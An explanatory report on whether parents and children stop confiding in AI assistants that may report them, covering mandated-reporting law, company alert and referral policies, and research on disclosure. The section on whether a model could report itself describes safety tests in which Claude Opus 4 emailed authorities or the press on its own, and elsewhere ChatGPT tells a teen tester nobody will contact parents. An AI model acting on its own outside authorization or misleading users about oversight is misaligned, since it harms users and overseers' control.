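# Would parents and children stop confiding in AI assistants that might report them?

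## What is a chilling effect on asking for help?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid doing something lawful or useful because they fear the consequences. The term comes from American free-speech law. Doctors, social workers and lawmakers have long worried that parents or children who need help may say nothing if the helper has to report what they say. The same worry now applies to AI assistants, because people confide many private troubles to them and some of their makers alert parents or the police about what users type.

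Dana and Marcus are invented examples. Dana has a six-week-old son and has slept about three hours a night since the birth. At four in the morning he will not stop crying, and she is frightened that she will shake him. She types this to the AI assistant on her phone, then stops before sending it because she remembers reading that AI companies call the police. Marcus is 13. His stepfather hit him with a belt on Sunday, and Marcus wants to ask an assistant whether that is normal and what he can do about it. His mother set up the account, and he does not know what she can see.

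Each of them is deciding whether to disclose, which means telling someone about abuse, neglect, violence, drug use, suicidal thoughts or difficulty in caring for a child. Help-seeking is broader and covers any approach to a person, service or machine for support, so Dana could seek help all night without disclosing anything.

### From free speech to asking for help

Justice Felix Frankfurter introduced the idea of a chilling effect in 1952, when the US Supreme Court struck down a loyalty oath that Oklahoma required of its public employees (Canes-Wrone and Dorf, 2015, *Measuring the Chilling Effect*). He worried that such an oath would make teachers timid about ideas and associations that no law could forbid. Under the definition that has since become standard among lawyers, which Penney (2022) criticises in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, a chilling effect occurs when people censor themselves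 because they fear legal punishment or a loss of privacy, even though what they wanted to say or do was lawful or even desirable.

When the idea is applied to family life instead of politics, "lawful or desirable" has to describe the act of telling someone, not the conduct being disclosed. A father who has broken his son's arm has committed a crime, but admitting it to a therapist is lawful, and it helps the boy if it leads to treatment or rescue. Fear has a chilling effect when it keeps the father from telling the therapist, whereas fear that keeps him from hitting his son again is ordinary deterrence, which lawmakers want.

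Canes-Wrone and Dorf also give an economic reason why speech is so easily chilled. The speaker bears all of the legal risk but gets only part of the benefit, because much of the value of speech goes to other people. Similarly, if Dana speaks up, her son may benefit the most, but she would face any investigation.

### Who has to report, and when

A mandated reporter is someone the law requires to report suspected child abuse or neglect to the authorities. The report usually goes to a child protection agency, the public body that receives and investigates such cases. In the United States, people often call this agency child protective services, or CPS.

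American laws on reporting child abuse began with doctors. In 1962 the physician C. Henry Kempe and colleagues published "The Battered-Child Syndrome" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, asserting that physicians had a particular responsibility to diagnose and report abuse. Kempe recommended reporting laws at a federal meeting that year, four states passed them in 1963, and every state had one by 1967 (Braunold, 2023, *Why 1962 Matters in the History of Clinicians' Responses*). In 1974 Congress passed the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act, which made federal money conditional on such laws.

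Pediatricians did much of the lobbying, according to Pleck (1987), in *Pediatric Awakening*, but the profession was divided. The American Medical Association argued in 1964 against placing the main burden on health professionals, and Braunold notes that some doctors thought a reporting law might discourage adults from seeking medical care for a child. This objection is about as old as the laws. Senator Walter Mondale, a leading sponsor of the 1974 act, wanted more reporting, but at a hearing in 1973 he conceded part of the objection, saying that parents who knew they had a problem were afraid to come in because they expected an indictment or the loss of their children.

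The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum explains in *Child Abuse Reporting Laws* (1999) that legislators modeled the laws on public health reporting of infectious diseases and gunshot wounds, in which a doctor notifies a public agency and the agency investigates. On this view, clinicians are badly placed to investigate a family, so the law should require them only to report their suspicions. Legislators deliberately set a low threshold and accepted that some reports would be false alarms. The analogy is weakest on disclosure, which matters most here, because a parent may have far more reason to hide a child's bruise from a doctor than a patient has to hide a measles rash.

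The duty soon spread well beyond medicine. By May 2023, about 46 states listed professions that must report, according to the Children's Bureau's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023). All of them listed health workers, 44 listed school staff, 38 listed counselors and therapists, 29 listed clergy, and six listed computer technicians. About 17 states required everyone to report, and most of those also kept a list of professions.

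In most states, a reasonable suspicion triggers the duty to report. The law usually covers professionals who, in the course of their job, suspect or have reason to believe that someone has abused or neglected a child. They pass on the facts behind the suspicion and do not have to prove anything. Some states give them as little as 24 hours to do so. *Forensic Evaluations and Mandated Reporting of Child Abuse* (2010), a review in a psychiatry and law journal, explains that failing to report is typically a misdemeanor that carries a fine, that most states also let the child's representatives sue, and that every state shields people who report in good faith. Professionals who are in doubt therefore have more legal reason to report than to stay silent.

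If Marcus told his story to a teacher, the teacher would probably report it. A report is less certain in Dana's case, because she has not harmed her son and a frightening thought is not abuse. But the Children's Bureau notes a second common standard, which covers a child in conditions that would reasonably result in harm, and a nervous nurse might decide that Dana's situation in her kitchen at four in the morning meets it. Dana cannot tell in advance whether the nurse would report her.

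Conditional confidentiality and privilege are both distinct from mandated reporting. Most therapists offer conditional confidentiality, a promise of secrecy with stated exceptions such as abuse or risk to life. Privilege is the legal right to keep certain conversations private. State laws most often reject it as an excuse for not reporting when the conversation was between doctor and patient or between spouses, and most often preserve it between lawyer and client.

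A duty to warn is a legal duty to alert a threatened person or the police when a client poses a serious danger. In the United States it grew out of *Tarasoff*, a 1970s California case about a patient who killed a young woman after telling a therapist he intended to. The duty to warn concerns violence a client may commit in the future, while child abuse reporting also covers past harm by anyone and requires only suspicion.

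Reporting rules differ a good deal between countries. John, Mani and Jose (2026) compare five countries in *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*. India requires everyone, including therapists, to report suspected sexual abuse of a child and punishes those who do not. Canada combines a duty to report with some room for professional judgment. The United Kingdom has historically left more to discretion and was moving towards limited mandates when they wrote. Appelbaum described a Dutch arrangement of the 1990s in which a report led to a confidential inquiry and an offer of support, and officials considered removing a child only if that failed or the parents would not cooperate. The Dutch example suggests that fear depends on what happens after a report as well as on whether anyone makes one.

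### Four ways to respond to an expected report

Some people who expect a report stay away, though not all do. Dana, for example, deletes her message and closes the app, so she gets no help and nobody learns that she was there.

Others ask for help but hide the key fact. Dana asks how to settle a crying baby and gets sound advice about feeding and swaddling that has nothing to do with the danger. This fits Penney's criticism of the standard definition, which is that fear mainly shapes behaviour, so people keep talking but in ways they think are acceptable. In one respect this may be worse than not asking at all, because the helper believes that the problem was tiredness and that the advice dealt with it.

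Displacement means taking the problem to another, less watched source of help. Marcus might ask a friend, search the web, or open a different assistant under a false age. He would be better off with a good school counselor than with a chatbot, but he might be much worse off on a forum full of strangers. A service that judges the harm by the drop in users' disclosures will overstate it if its former users are getting decent help elsewhere.

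Some people speak anyway. They may think the help is worth the risk, be too desperate to weigh the risk, or want the assistant to report what they say. Marcus may have hoped for months that an adult would step in. If so, an assistant that promised never to tell anyone would not be offering what he wants.

The same person can respond in several of these ways in one conversation. A boy who begins by asking about "a friend" may tell the rest if the first answer goes well. Whether reporting protects more children than it leaves unheard depends largely on how many people respond in each way.

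### Belief counts, even when it is wrong

All four responses turn on what Dana and Marcus think will happen. A rough sum shows how. Suppose Dana speaks only if

H > p × C

where H is the value of the help she expects, C is the harm of losing her son, and p is the chance, as she sees it, that speaking will lead to that. If C is a thousand times as large as H, then a p of one in five hundred is enough to keep her quiet. A small chance of a catastrophe can outweigh a near-certainty of useful advice. For Marcus the sign may be reversed: if he wants someone to intervene, a greater chance of a report is a reason to talk.

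The law affects that sum only through p, which is a belief. *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) proposes a psychological model based on the same idea. Dataveillance is the automated, continuous collection and analysis of people's digital traces. In this model, people who feel more watched think bad outcomes are more likely, which makes communicating less attractive and weakens their intention to do it. The paper cites the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who argues that knowing surveillance is possible can inhibit people as much as surveillance itself.

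People can overestimate or underestimate the chance of being reported. Dana may keep quiet because she fears a police call that her assistant's maker would never make. Marcus may confide in an account that sends alerts to his mother, and find out afterwards. Patients can misjudge therapists too, since Appelbaum reports that clinicians quite often fail to make reports that the law requires, and that some patients enter treatment without knowing the law at all. These patients speak freely until the therapist makes a report. Explaining the exceptions to confidentiality clearly at the start spares them that shock, though it may also frighten off people who would otherwise have talked.

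Courts have struggled with cases in which people are silenced by something they cannot show is happening. *Chill* (2026), an article in the *Texas Law Review*, criticises two such Supreme Court decisions. In *Laird v. Tatum*, the plaintiffs objected to army surveillance of lawful protest groups. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, lawyers and journalists had stopped discussing confidential matters by phone because the government might be listening. The Court held that neither group could sue because a merely "subjective" chill was not an injury, and in *Clapper* it faulted the plaintiffs for failing to show that anyone had intercepted or was likely to intercept their calls. *Chill* argues that the self-censorship was real whether or not anyone was listening. The same seems true of seeking help, since a mother who stays silent because of a false rumour still goes without help.

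Publicity may therefore matter as much as policy. If a company quietly began reporting users, nobody's behaviour might change for months, but one widely shared news story could stop people confiding even in services that report nothing. Büchi and colleagues hypothesise that people pull back sharply after such a shock and then mostly, but not wholly, return to their old habits, so that repeated shocks lower the normal level of openness.

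### Why the effect is hard to measure

A clinic can count the patients who tell a therapist about violence at home, but not those who never booked an appointment. Official figures on child abuse have the same gap. *Educating early childhood care and education providers to improve knowledge and attitudes*, which reports on a trial of training for childcare staff, gives several reasons why substantiated cases fall well short of the true number, including that many victims never disclose and many cases never reach an investigator.

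Canes-Wrone and Dorf point out that measuring a chill on speech requires data on how much people said, or how well they said it, before and after a law took effect. They could find no such data, so they studied abortion, where states differ in their laws and annual counts exist. They examined whether laws against late abortions were followed by a fall in lawful abortions in roughly the month before the forbidden period. The laws did not cover those procedures, so a fall would point to fear. Nobody keeps a comparable count of messages that people thought of sending to a doctor, a hotline or a chatbot. Suneal Bedi complains that scholars have hardly tested whether the chilling effect exists even in free-speech law, where judges constantly invoke it.

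Where counts exist, they are easy to misread. If disclosures fall after a new reporting rule, families may be keeping problems to themselves, confiding in someone else, or safer than before. If reports to the agency rise, more people may be confiding, or professionals may be passing on a larger share of what they already hear.

Researchers often work around the missing records by asking people whether they would tell a counselor about something if the counselor had to report it. The answers are informative about people's beliefs, but people may not act as they say they would. Someone answering at a desk, with no crying baby in the room, may overestimate their own caution, or may say they would be candid because that sounds responsible. Answering can also carry the same risk of being reported that the study is about. In the 17 or so states where everyone must report, researchers must too,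 so a parent with something to hide has as much reason to mislead them as to mislead a social worker. Adults who kept quiet as children and spoke later can explain what stopped them, but studies of these adults also miss people who have still told nobody.

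## Which AI assistants pass on what users tell them, and to whom?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published a fairly detailed account of when it passes on what users type. It alerts the parents of some teenagers, reports some users to the police, and sends reports of child sexual abuse imagery to a national clearinghouse. Its published policies include no step for telling a child protection agency that someone is hurting a child at home. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has also reported users to the police but has explained much less about how it decides when to do so.

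### How a parental alert reaches a parent

OpenAI can alert a parent only if the parent and the teenager have linked their ChatGPT accounts. Both must opt in, as Fortune (2026) notes, and either can send the invitation. A teenager can link to only one parent at a time. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, updated in late November 2026, alerts may take a few hours to start working after the accounts are linked. Marcus's mother set up his account, but if she never linked it to one of her own, she will get no alerts.

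After that, software checks what the teenager types. According to OpenAI's help page from August 2026, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a small team of specially trained reviewers looks at the case if the software detects signs of serious self-harm. If the reviewers decide that the teenager seems to be in acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. A stranger may therefore read some of what the teenager wrote before the parent hears anything. Alerts about violence may follow a different review process, which OpenAI has not explained.

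The alert is short. It gives the type of concern, mentions any action against the account, and may link to support resources. One that testers received in August 2026 began "We recently detected a prompt from your child" and went on to mention suicide or self-harm. Alerts leave out the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not give parents a transcript if they ask. The parent learns that something may be wrong but has to ask the child what it is.

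A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts, but OpenAI then notifies the parent of the unlinking.

When OpenAI launched the alerts, it wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that some would be false alarms, but that it preferred those to staying silent. American legislators made a similar choice when they required doctors and teachers to report on suspicion. OpenAI also said it was still working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

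### Abuse at home does not trigger an alert

At the launch in September 2025, alerts covered only self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI added alerts about teenagers whose accounts it bans for violent activity. According to an update to OpenAI's *자녀 보호 기능 소개* (2025), the Korean edition of the launch announcement, these alerts are not meant for fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. The August help page listed serious self-harm concerns and bans for conversations about violence as the two triggers.

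On August 18 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections it turns on for users it believes are between 13 and 17. It promised further alerts about eating disorders in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), and the late October version of *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists them as a third trigger. By late November the company was also introducing alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends a teenager's account over a serious concern about violence or harm to others. Abuse or neglect by someone at home was not a listed trigger in August and still is not.

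If Marcus tells ChatGPT that his stepfather hit him with a belt, his mother will therefore probably not be told. If he adds that he wants to die, the reviewers may decide to alert her. If he keeps writing about hurting his stepfather, ChatGPT may end the chat and OpenAI may notify her, although ordinary anger is not supposed to count. The triggers cover only harm that the teenager might do to himself or others, not harm that someone else is doing to him. An alert might not help him, since the parent who receives it may be the abuser or side with the abuser.

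Marcus would probably get advice, but he would still have to tell someone himself. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, the research arm of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when testers described danger from another person, such as an aggressive brother.

### Do the alerts arrive?

The same assessment tested whether parents receive alerts about the dangers on the list. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent account, and divided them among four invented teenagers. One was suicidal, one was cutting herself, and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers were explicit from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert. The suicidal character also lived with an abusive father,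 but the test did not examine how OpenAI handles abuse.

The Institute also ran large sets of mental-health prompts on two other linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds, one before ChatGPT for Teens launched and one after. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline.

| Test | Prompts | Prompts calling for a crisis resource | Alerts | Timing |
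|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | Conversations of up to an hour | Every conversation was explicit | 0 | None arrived |
| One account before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| One account after the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within the hour of testing on those topics |

Counting alerts per prompt makes the system look worse than it is, because a parent needs one timely warning, not 251. The three-day delay and the lack of alerts on the new accounts are more troubling. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any single one is. That may be right, but four alerts are too few to establish it.

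After reviewing a draft, OpenAI offered the Institute another explanation, which was that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The Institute checked its new accounts, found that only some had been linked that long, and stood by its interpretation. An OpenAI representative said in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) that the company uses the wait to check the adult's identity, so that it does not connect a teenager to the wrong parent or to someone dangerous. The representative added that OpenAI had committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts were linked. The linking delay could explain some of the missing alerts, but not one that came three days late.

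On a linked account, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it was nonjudgmental and would not contact parents. The model may not send the alerts itself, but a teenager would naturally take this to mean that nobody would alert their parents. Other testers registered as 19-year-olds, then talked about middle school and said they were 13. OpenAI's age prediction never moved them to the teen version during seven days and about 1,000 prompts, so a teenager who lies about their age at sign-up may avoid alerts altogether.

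The number of families the alerts could reach is unknown. In an earlier article, the Youth AI Safety Institute said that outsiders still could not tell how many accounts were linked or how often the system fails to send an alert when it should.

### When OpenAI reports a user to the police

A police referral is a report about a user that an AI company sends to law enforcement on its own initiative. Users of any age can be referred, so referrals matter more to Dana than parental alerts do. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes OpenAI's process. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff then review them, considering the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of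 harm to others".

This threshold is much higher than the reasonable suspicion that obliges a teacher to report, and closer to a therapist's duty to warn. According to Gizmodo's summary, an earlier version of the rule similarly let human reviewers report a user who posed an imminent threat to others.

That version was criticized after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed a parent and an 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, before dying by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's first ChatGPT account the previous summer over discussions of gun violence. Some of its safety staff had wanted to alert the police, but the company decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions'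 about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). The shooter later used a second account, and OpenAI has declined to tell a journalist whether its systems ever flagged it.

OpenAI says that it has since strengthened its referral protocol and would report the first account if it discovered it today. Reviewers now have considerable discretion. OpenAI's April post describes the criteria as flexible because a user may pose an imminent and credible risk without having mentioned a target, a method or a time. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticized the company for still not explaining the system in detail. By then OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over its failure to report the shooter. Such lawsuits push a company towards reporting more, because a victim's family can sue over a missed warning, while a user who says nothing out of fear is unlikely to sue.

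On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 police referrals from July through September. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users by OpenAI's count, so that is roughly one referral for every five million users. OpenAI gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for any earlier quarter, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge. The company also has not disclosed how often it reports parents who write that they are afraid of hurting a child. It plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

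One of OpenAI's two examples of referrals making a difference involved a father. Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of talking with ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, according to press reports that Rijo (2026) summarises in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August on condition that he wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

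If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life, which is the kind of rescue supporters of reporting have in mind. But the lawyer's objection matters for other parents, because a sentence about hurting a child can look very different when read with the question that prompted it.

Dana's message would have little in common with a two-month plan. She doesn't intend to hurt her son and is asking for help so that she won't. A reviewer following the wording of OpenAI's rule would probably not report her, but flexible criteria are hard to predict from outside. A police referral about a parent could also lead to a child protection investigation even if the officers found no crime, because police are mandated reporters in most states.

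### Reports of child sexual abuse imagery

OpenAI chooses to make police referrals, but US law requires OpenAI and other online providers to report any apparent child sexual abuse imagery they learn of on their services. These reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse. Since 2024, providers have also had to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of minors. The law does not require them to search for such material, though OpenAI says it works to detect it.

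OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC from January through June 2026, which is more than 300 for every police referral if both continued at the same rate. According to OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting*, the reports may include the material itself and information about the user and the child, and NCMEC sends them on to law enforcement. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image, so the total is not a count of people.

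Nearly all of these reports probably have nothing to do with a parent or child asking for help, since the number of reports is almost the same as the number of pieces of content. A parent who saw only the total might still conclude that OpenAI reports families on a huge scale. OpenAI also reports what it calls child endangerment, which might sometimes include a child's own account of sexual abuse. The federal duty to report does not clearly cover such an account if it involves no imagery, trafficking or online enticement, and it does not cover a beating with a belt.

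Some adults might want help because they fear their own sexual interest in children. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced interventions meant to interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help. These adults may find it hard to know which messages would lead to an offer of help and which would lead to a report.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI

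Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults, so it has no equivalent of OpenAI's parental alerts. Its referrals to police have become public through arrests. In October 2026, sheriff's deputies in Florida arrested a woman who had allegedly threatened, in a conversation with Claude, to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and who later mentioned acquiring a new gun. Anthropic's human review team had flagged and reported the conversation, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). She faced a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026). The arrest report describes an automatic flag followed by human review, much like OpenAI's process. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared.

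The consultant Markus Brinsa counted two voluntary referrals by Anthropic within six weeks. The other concerned a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Brinsa notes that the company had published no threshold for either. Claude's users therefore have to infer the rule from news stories, which emphasise the risk. One headline described the woman as treating Claude like a diary, and Constantin (2026) wrote about the case under the title *'You are never truly anonymous'*. The psychology of surveillance suggests that a single widely shared story can stop people from confiding, so coverage like this could affect parents who would never threaten anyone.

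Google's policy on government requests allows it to give information to an agency if it reasonably believes that doing so could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and Google gives school shootings and suicide prevention as examples. The policy covers Google's services in general and was not designed around Gemini, its AI assistant. When Google began offering Gemini to children under 13 in 2025, it said that parents could turn the assistant off and would get a notification the first time their child used it. Parents would not learn from that notification what their child had said.

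Meta says in its community standards, which it developed for posts on Facebook and Instagram, that it works with law enforcement when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm. In October 2025 the company announced that parents would be able to see the topics their teenagers discuss with its AI, and in February 2026 it said it was building alerts about conversations on suicide and self-harm. A list of topics may reveal less about a conversation than an OpenAI alert does, but parents would see it even when there is no emergency, so it could expose far more teenagers who are only asking questions. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers, including those involving chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

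Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, introduced weekly emails for parents in March 2025. The emails show how much time a teenager spends on the service and which characters the teenager talks to most, but not the conversations. In November 2025 the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended chats. It therefore no longer has to decide whether to report what those users say in such chats, at least if they give their real age, but some of them may have lost a place to confide.

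### Could a model make the report itself?

In all the known referrals, people at the company appear to have decided whether to contact the police. A model with access to email could in principle contact them on its own. Anthropic raised this possibility in its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4. In some tests, when researchers gave the model access to tools and told it to act boldly, it sometimes emailed the authorities or the press about serious wrongdoing. The tests involved wrongdoing such as fraud in a clinical trial, so they aren't direct evidence of what a model would do if a frightened mother confided in it.

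Both companies have since told their models not to do this. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that Claude should for now basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, because its judgment is not yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to adopt the goal of enforcing law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

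If Dana asks an assistant whether it will call the police, it can therefore accurately say no. But that answer is misleading if it doesn't mention that the company's reviewers can call them. Users who accept the answer and then read about an arrest may reasonably stop believing anything an assistant tells them about privacy, even when it is complete and true.

### Does any law require an AI company to report abuse?

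No US statute expressly makes an AI company a mandated reporter of abuse that a user describes in conversation. A chatbot does not belong to any of the professions that state laws usually list, even if people use it like a therapist. Newer laws on companion chatbots focus on suicide. California's, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to refer them to crisis services, but it does not require operators to report child abuse. Proposals for an AI duty to warn would go further.

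The legal position of the human reviewers is less clear, because in some states everyone has a duty to report abuse, and reviewers, unlike the software, are people. A reviewer in Texas, one of those states, might have a personal duty to report Marcus's message if she read it. Legislators were presumably thinking of neighbors and relatives, not employees reading messages from strangers who may live thousands of miles away. The problem may seldom come up at present, because abuse at home is not one of the triggers that send a teenager's chat to reviewers for a parental alert, but a company would face it as soon as it started looking for abuse.

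The European Union's Digital Services Act may come closer to a general duty to report. It requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. That could cover a child's account of severe violence at home. But it is unsettled how far a private conversation with an assistant counts as hosting, and a single blow with a belt might not meet the standard.

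US federal privacy law allows, but does not require, the providers it covers to disclose the content of communications to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Within that limit, each company can decide which conversations to report.

### How chats reach the courts

Companies can also disclose chats long after a conversation has ended, if someone requests them. According to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, in the second half of 2025 the company disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 government requests for information other than the content of chats (such as account details), 62 of 75 requests for content, and one of 10 emergency requests. In the first half of 2026, the number of requests rose to 620 for non-content information, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. Requests for content roughly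 doubled in six months, though all these totals are tiny compared with the number of users.

They also leave out private lawsuits, which may worry a parent more. Federal law generally stops email and messaging companies from giving the content of messages to a private litigant, even one with a subpoena. It is unsettled whether chats with an AI have the same protection. The protection is also weaker when the AI company is a party to the case. In the copyright lawsuit that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. An earlier order in the case had required OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted.

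In a custody dispute, the other parent can usually get a user's messages without going through the AI company. Suppose Dana and her son's father separate. His lawyer can ask her to produce any messages relevant to her care of the baby, and a judge can order her to comply if she refuses. If she deletes them once a dispute is under way, the court may penalise her for destroying evidence. The father may also have seen them on a shared tablet. The judge would then have to decide whether a message about being afraid of shaking the baby shows that Dana is dangerous or that she was responsible enough to ask for help.

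If Dana had told a therapist instead, she could have argued that the conversation was privileged, although many states limit that privilege when a parent's mental health is at issue. No comparable privilege exists for conversations with an AI assistant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this in a July 2025 podcast interview. He said that people confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist or lawyer, and that a court could require OpenAI to produce what they said. Dana's words could therefore be used in court even if the company that made her assistant never reported anyone.

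## Do parents hold back when they expect to be reported?

Some parents do hold back. In interviews, mothers who used drugs during pregnancy or lived with a violent partner have described skipping appointments, hiding things from doctors and dropping friends because they feared losing their children. Others kept every appointment but didn't mention the problem, and a few attended more regularly out of fear. This evidence comes from clinics, shelters, a domestic violence hotline and child protection cases, and none of it concerns AI assistants. It is strong evidence that fear keeps some parents silent, but much weaker evidence of how many.

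### Drug use during pregnancy

Much of the research concerns pregnant women who drink or use drugs. *Understanding Barriers to Disclosure of and Treatment for Substance Use During Pregnancy* (Ranasingha, Oni and Islam, 2026) pooled 19 studies, 15 of them American. Seventeen were qualitative, mostly long interviews with small groups. The women were often poor, in their late twenties or early thirties, and already had children. They most often used opioids. In 14 studies, fear of the child protection agency was a barrier to telling a doctor or midwife about drug use. Stigma was a barrier in 11.

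These counts are rough. The review's own summary table lists fear of the agency, or of losing custody, in 16 studies, and each study counts once whether two women raised the fear or twenty. Researchers have found this fear almost everywhere they have looked, but that does not mean three-quarters of pregnant women who use drugs feel it.

Some women avoided care. One patient in southern Appalachia had no prenatal care because people had told her the agency would step in if tests found cannabis. Others went to their appointments but kept quiet about their substance use. An Australian woman recalled that nobody tested her because she never looked intoxicated. She said she hid her use because of stigma and guilt, which she might have felt even if no law had required anyone to report her.

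The fear also affected friendships. A researcher named Stone interviewed 30 women, one of whom said, "I had stopped talking to everyone, period." She didn't know who might pass something on. A woman who thinks her friends are as dangerous as her midwife won't confide in them instead. Such caution had some basis. In another account in Stone's study, an abusive former boyfriend reported a woman's cannabis use to the agency in revenge for her leaving him.

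Many women were also unsure which drugs or behavior would lead to a report, and were reluctant to ask in case the question aroused suspicion. Dana would have the same difficulty. If she asked a nurse whether nurses report mothers who are afraid of shaking their babies, the nurse would probably guess that Dana was afraid of shaking hers.

Legalizing a drug does not necessarily remove the fear. In another of the pooled studies, Woodruff and colleagues interviewed 33 women in California who had used cannabis while pregnant after the state legalized recreational use. Fear of the agency was still one of the barriers, presumably because an agency can act on a risk to a baby even when the mother has committed no crime.

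Three of the 19 studies included women who sought prenatal care partly because they feared the agency, which is the effect lawmakers might hope for. Roberts and Pies interviewed 38 low-income women. One with a high-risk pregnancy said that fear of the agency made her not want to go, but that she cared more about her son and never missed an appointment. Another went because she didn't want anyone to take the baby. A clinic that counted only appointments would record both women as successes for reporting, but that count wouldn't show how much either of them told the staff.

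### Keeping in touch but hiding trouble

A poor mother who avoids people who might report her can lose help she needs, because they are often the same people who treat her children, teach them or help her find food. For *Child welfare involvement and contexts of poverty* (2016), the sociologist Kelley Fong interviewed 40 poor parents whom a child welfare agency had already investigated. She found that poverty had left families dependent on sources of support that then reported them.

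Fong's later article "Concealment and Constraint" (2019) draws on interviews with low-income mothers who worried about such reports. They generally kept using services but hid their hardship from the staff. Dana would be doing the same if she asked only how to settle her son.

Suppose a mother has run out of food but tells her pediatrician that the children are eating well. The checkup goes ahead and the vaccinations are up to date, but nobody mentions a food bank. The clinic's attendance figures show no chilling effect. If parents usually respond this way, studies that measure only missed appointments will overlook most of the harm.

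McTavish, Kimber and colleagues reviewed the experiences of mandated reporters in 2017, and later those of the people whom professionals report. The second review covered research up to December 2018 and pooled 35 articles, with the views of 821 caregivers (nearly all mothers), 50 adults who had been maltreated as children, and 28 children. Caregivers gave fear of a report as a reason for avoiding services in 12 of the articles, and for keeping important information from professionals in seven. In six, they made a special effort never to miss an appointment.

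In only two of the 35 articles had researchers set out to ask caregivers about mandatory reporting. In the others, the subject came up while they were studying something else, so the fear may be more widespread than 12 articles in 35 suggest. But the review is not fully independent of the one on drug use in pregnancy. Eighteen of the 35 articles concerned mothers who used drugs or alcohol, so the two reviews probably share some studies.

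McTavish and colleagues also tried to explain why fear drove some mothers away from services and made others attend. Mothers who attended wanted to show that they were good parents or to stop the agency from taking a child. If they then had a bad experience with the service or the agency, they were less likely to come back. The same mother might therefore attend out of fear at first and stay away later.

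About 19 of the articles described what caregivers thought of reporting, and all of them included negative opinions. For example, some caregivers felt their trust had been betrayed or didn't understand why the professional had reported them. One article also included a positive opinion, from a participant who thought a report could force parents into addiction treatment they needed.

### Survivors of domestic violence

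A parent with a violent partner has another reason to say nothing. Most American states treat a child's exposure to domestic violence as harm, so a call for help can lead to a case against the parent who made it.

*The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the largest survey on the subject. For six weeks in the spring of 2015, people waiting to chat online with an advocate from the US National Domestic Violence Hotline could answer a few questions, and about 40 percent agreed to. The analysis excluded minors and people seeking help for someone else, leaving 2,462 survivors. Their average age was 31, and 88 percent were women.

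| Experience | Share | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Had at some time not asked someone for help, fearing that the person would have to report it | 35% | All respondents |
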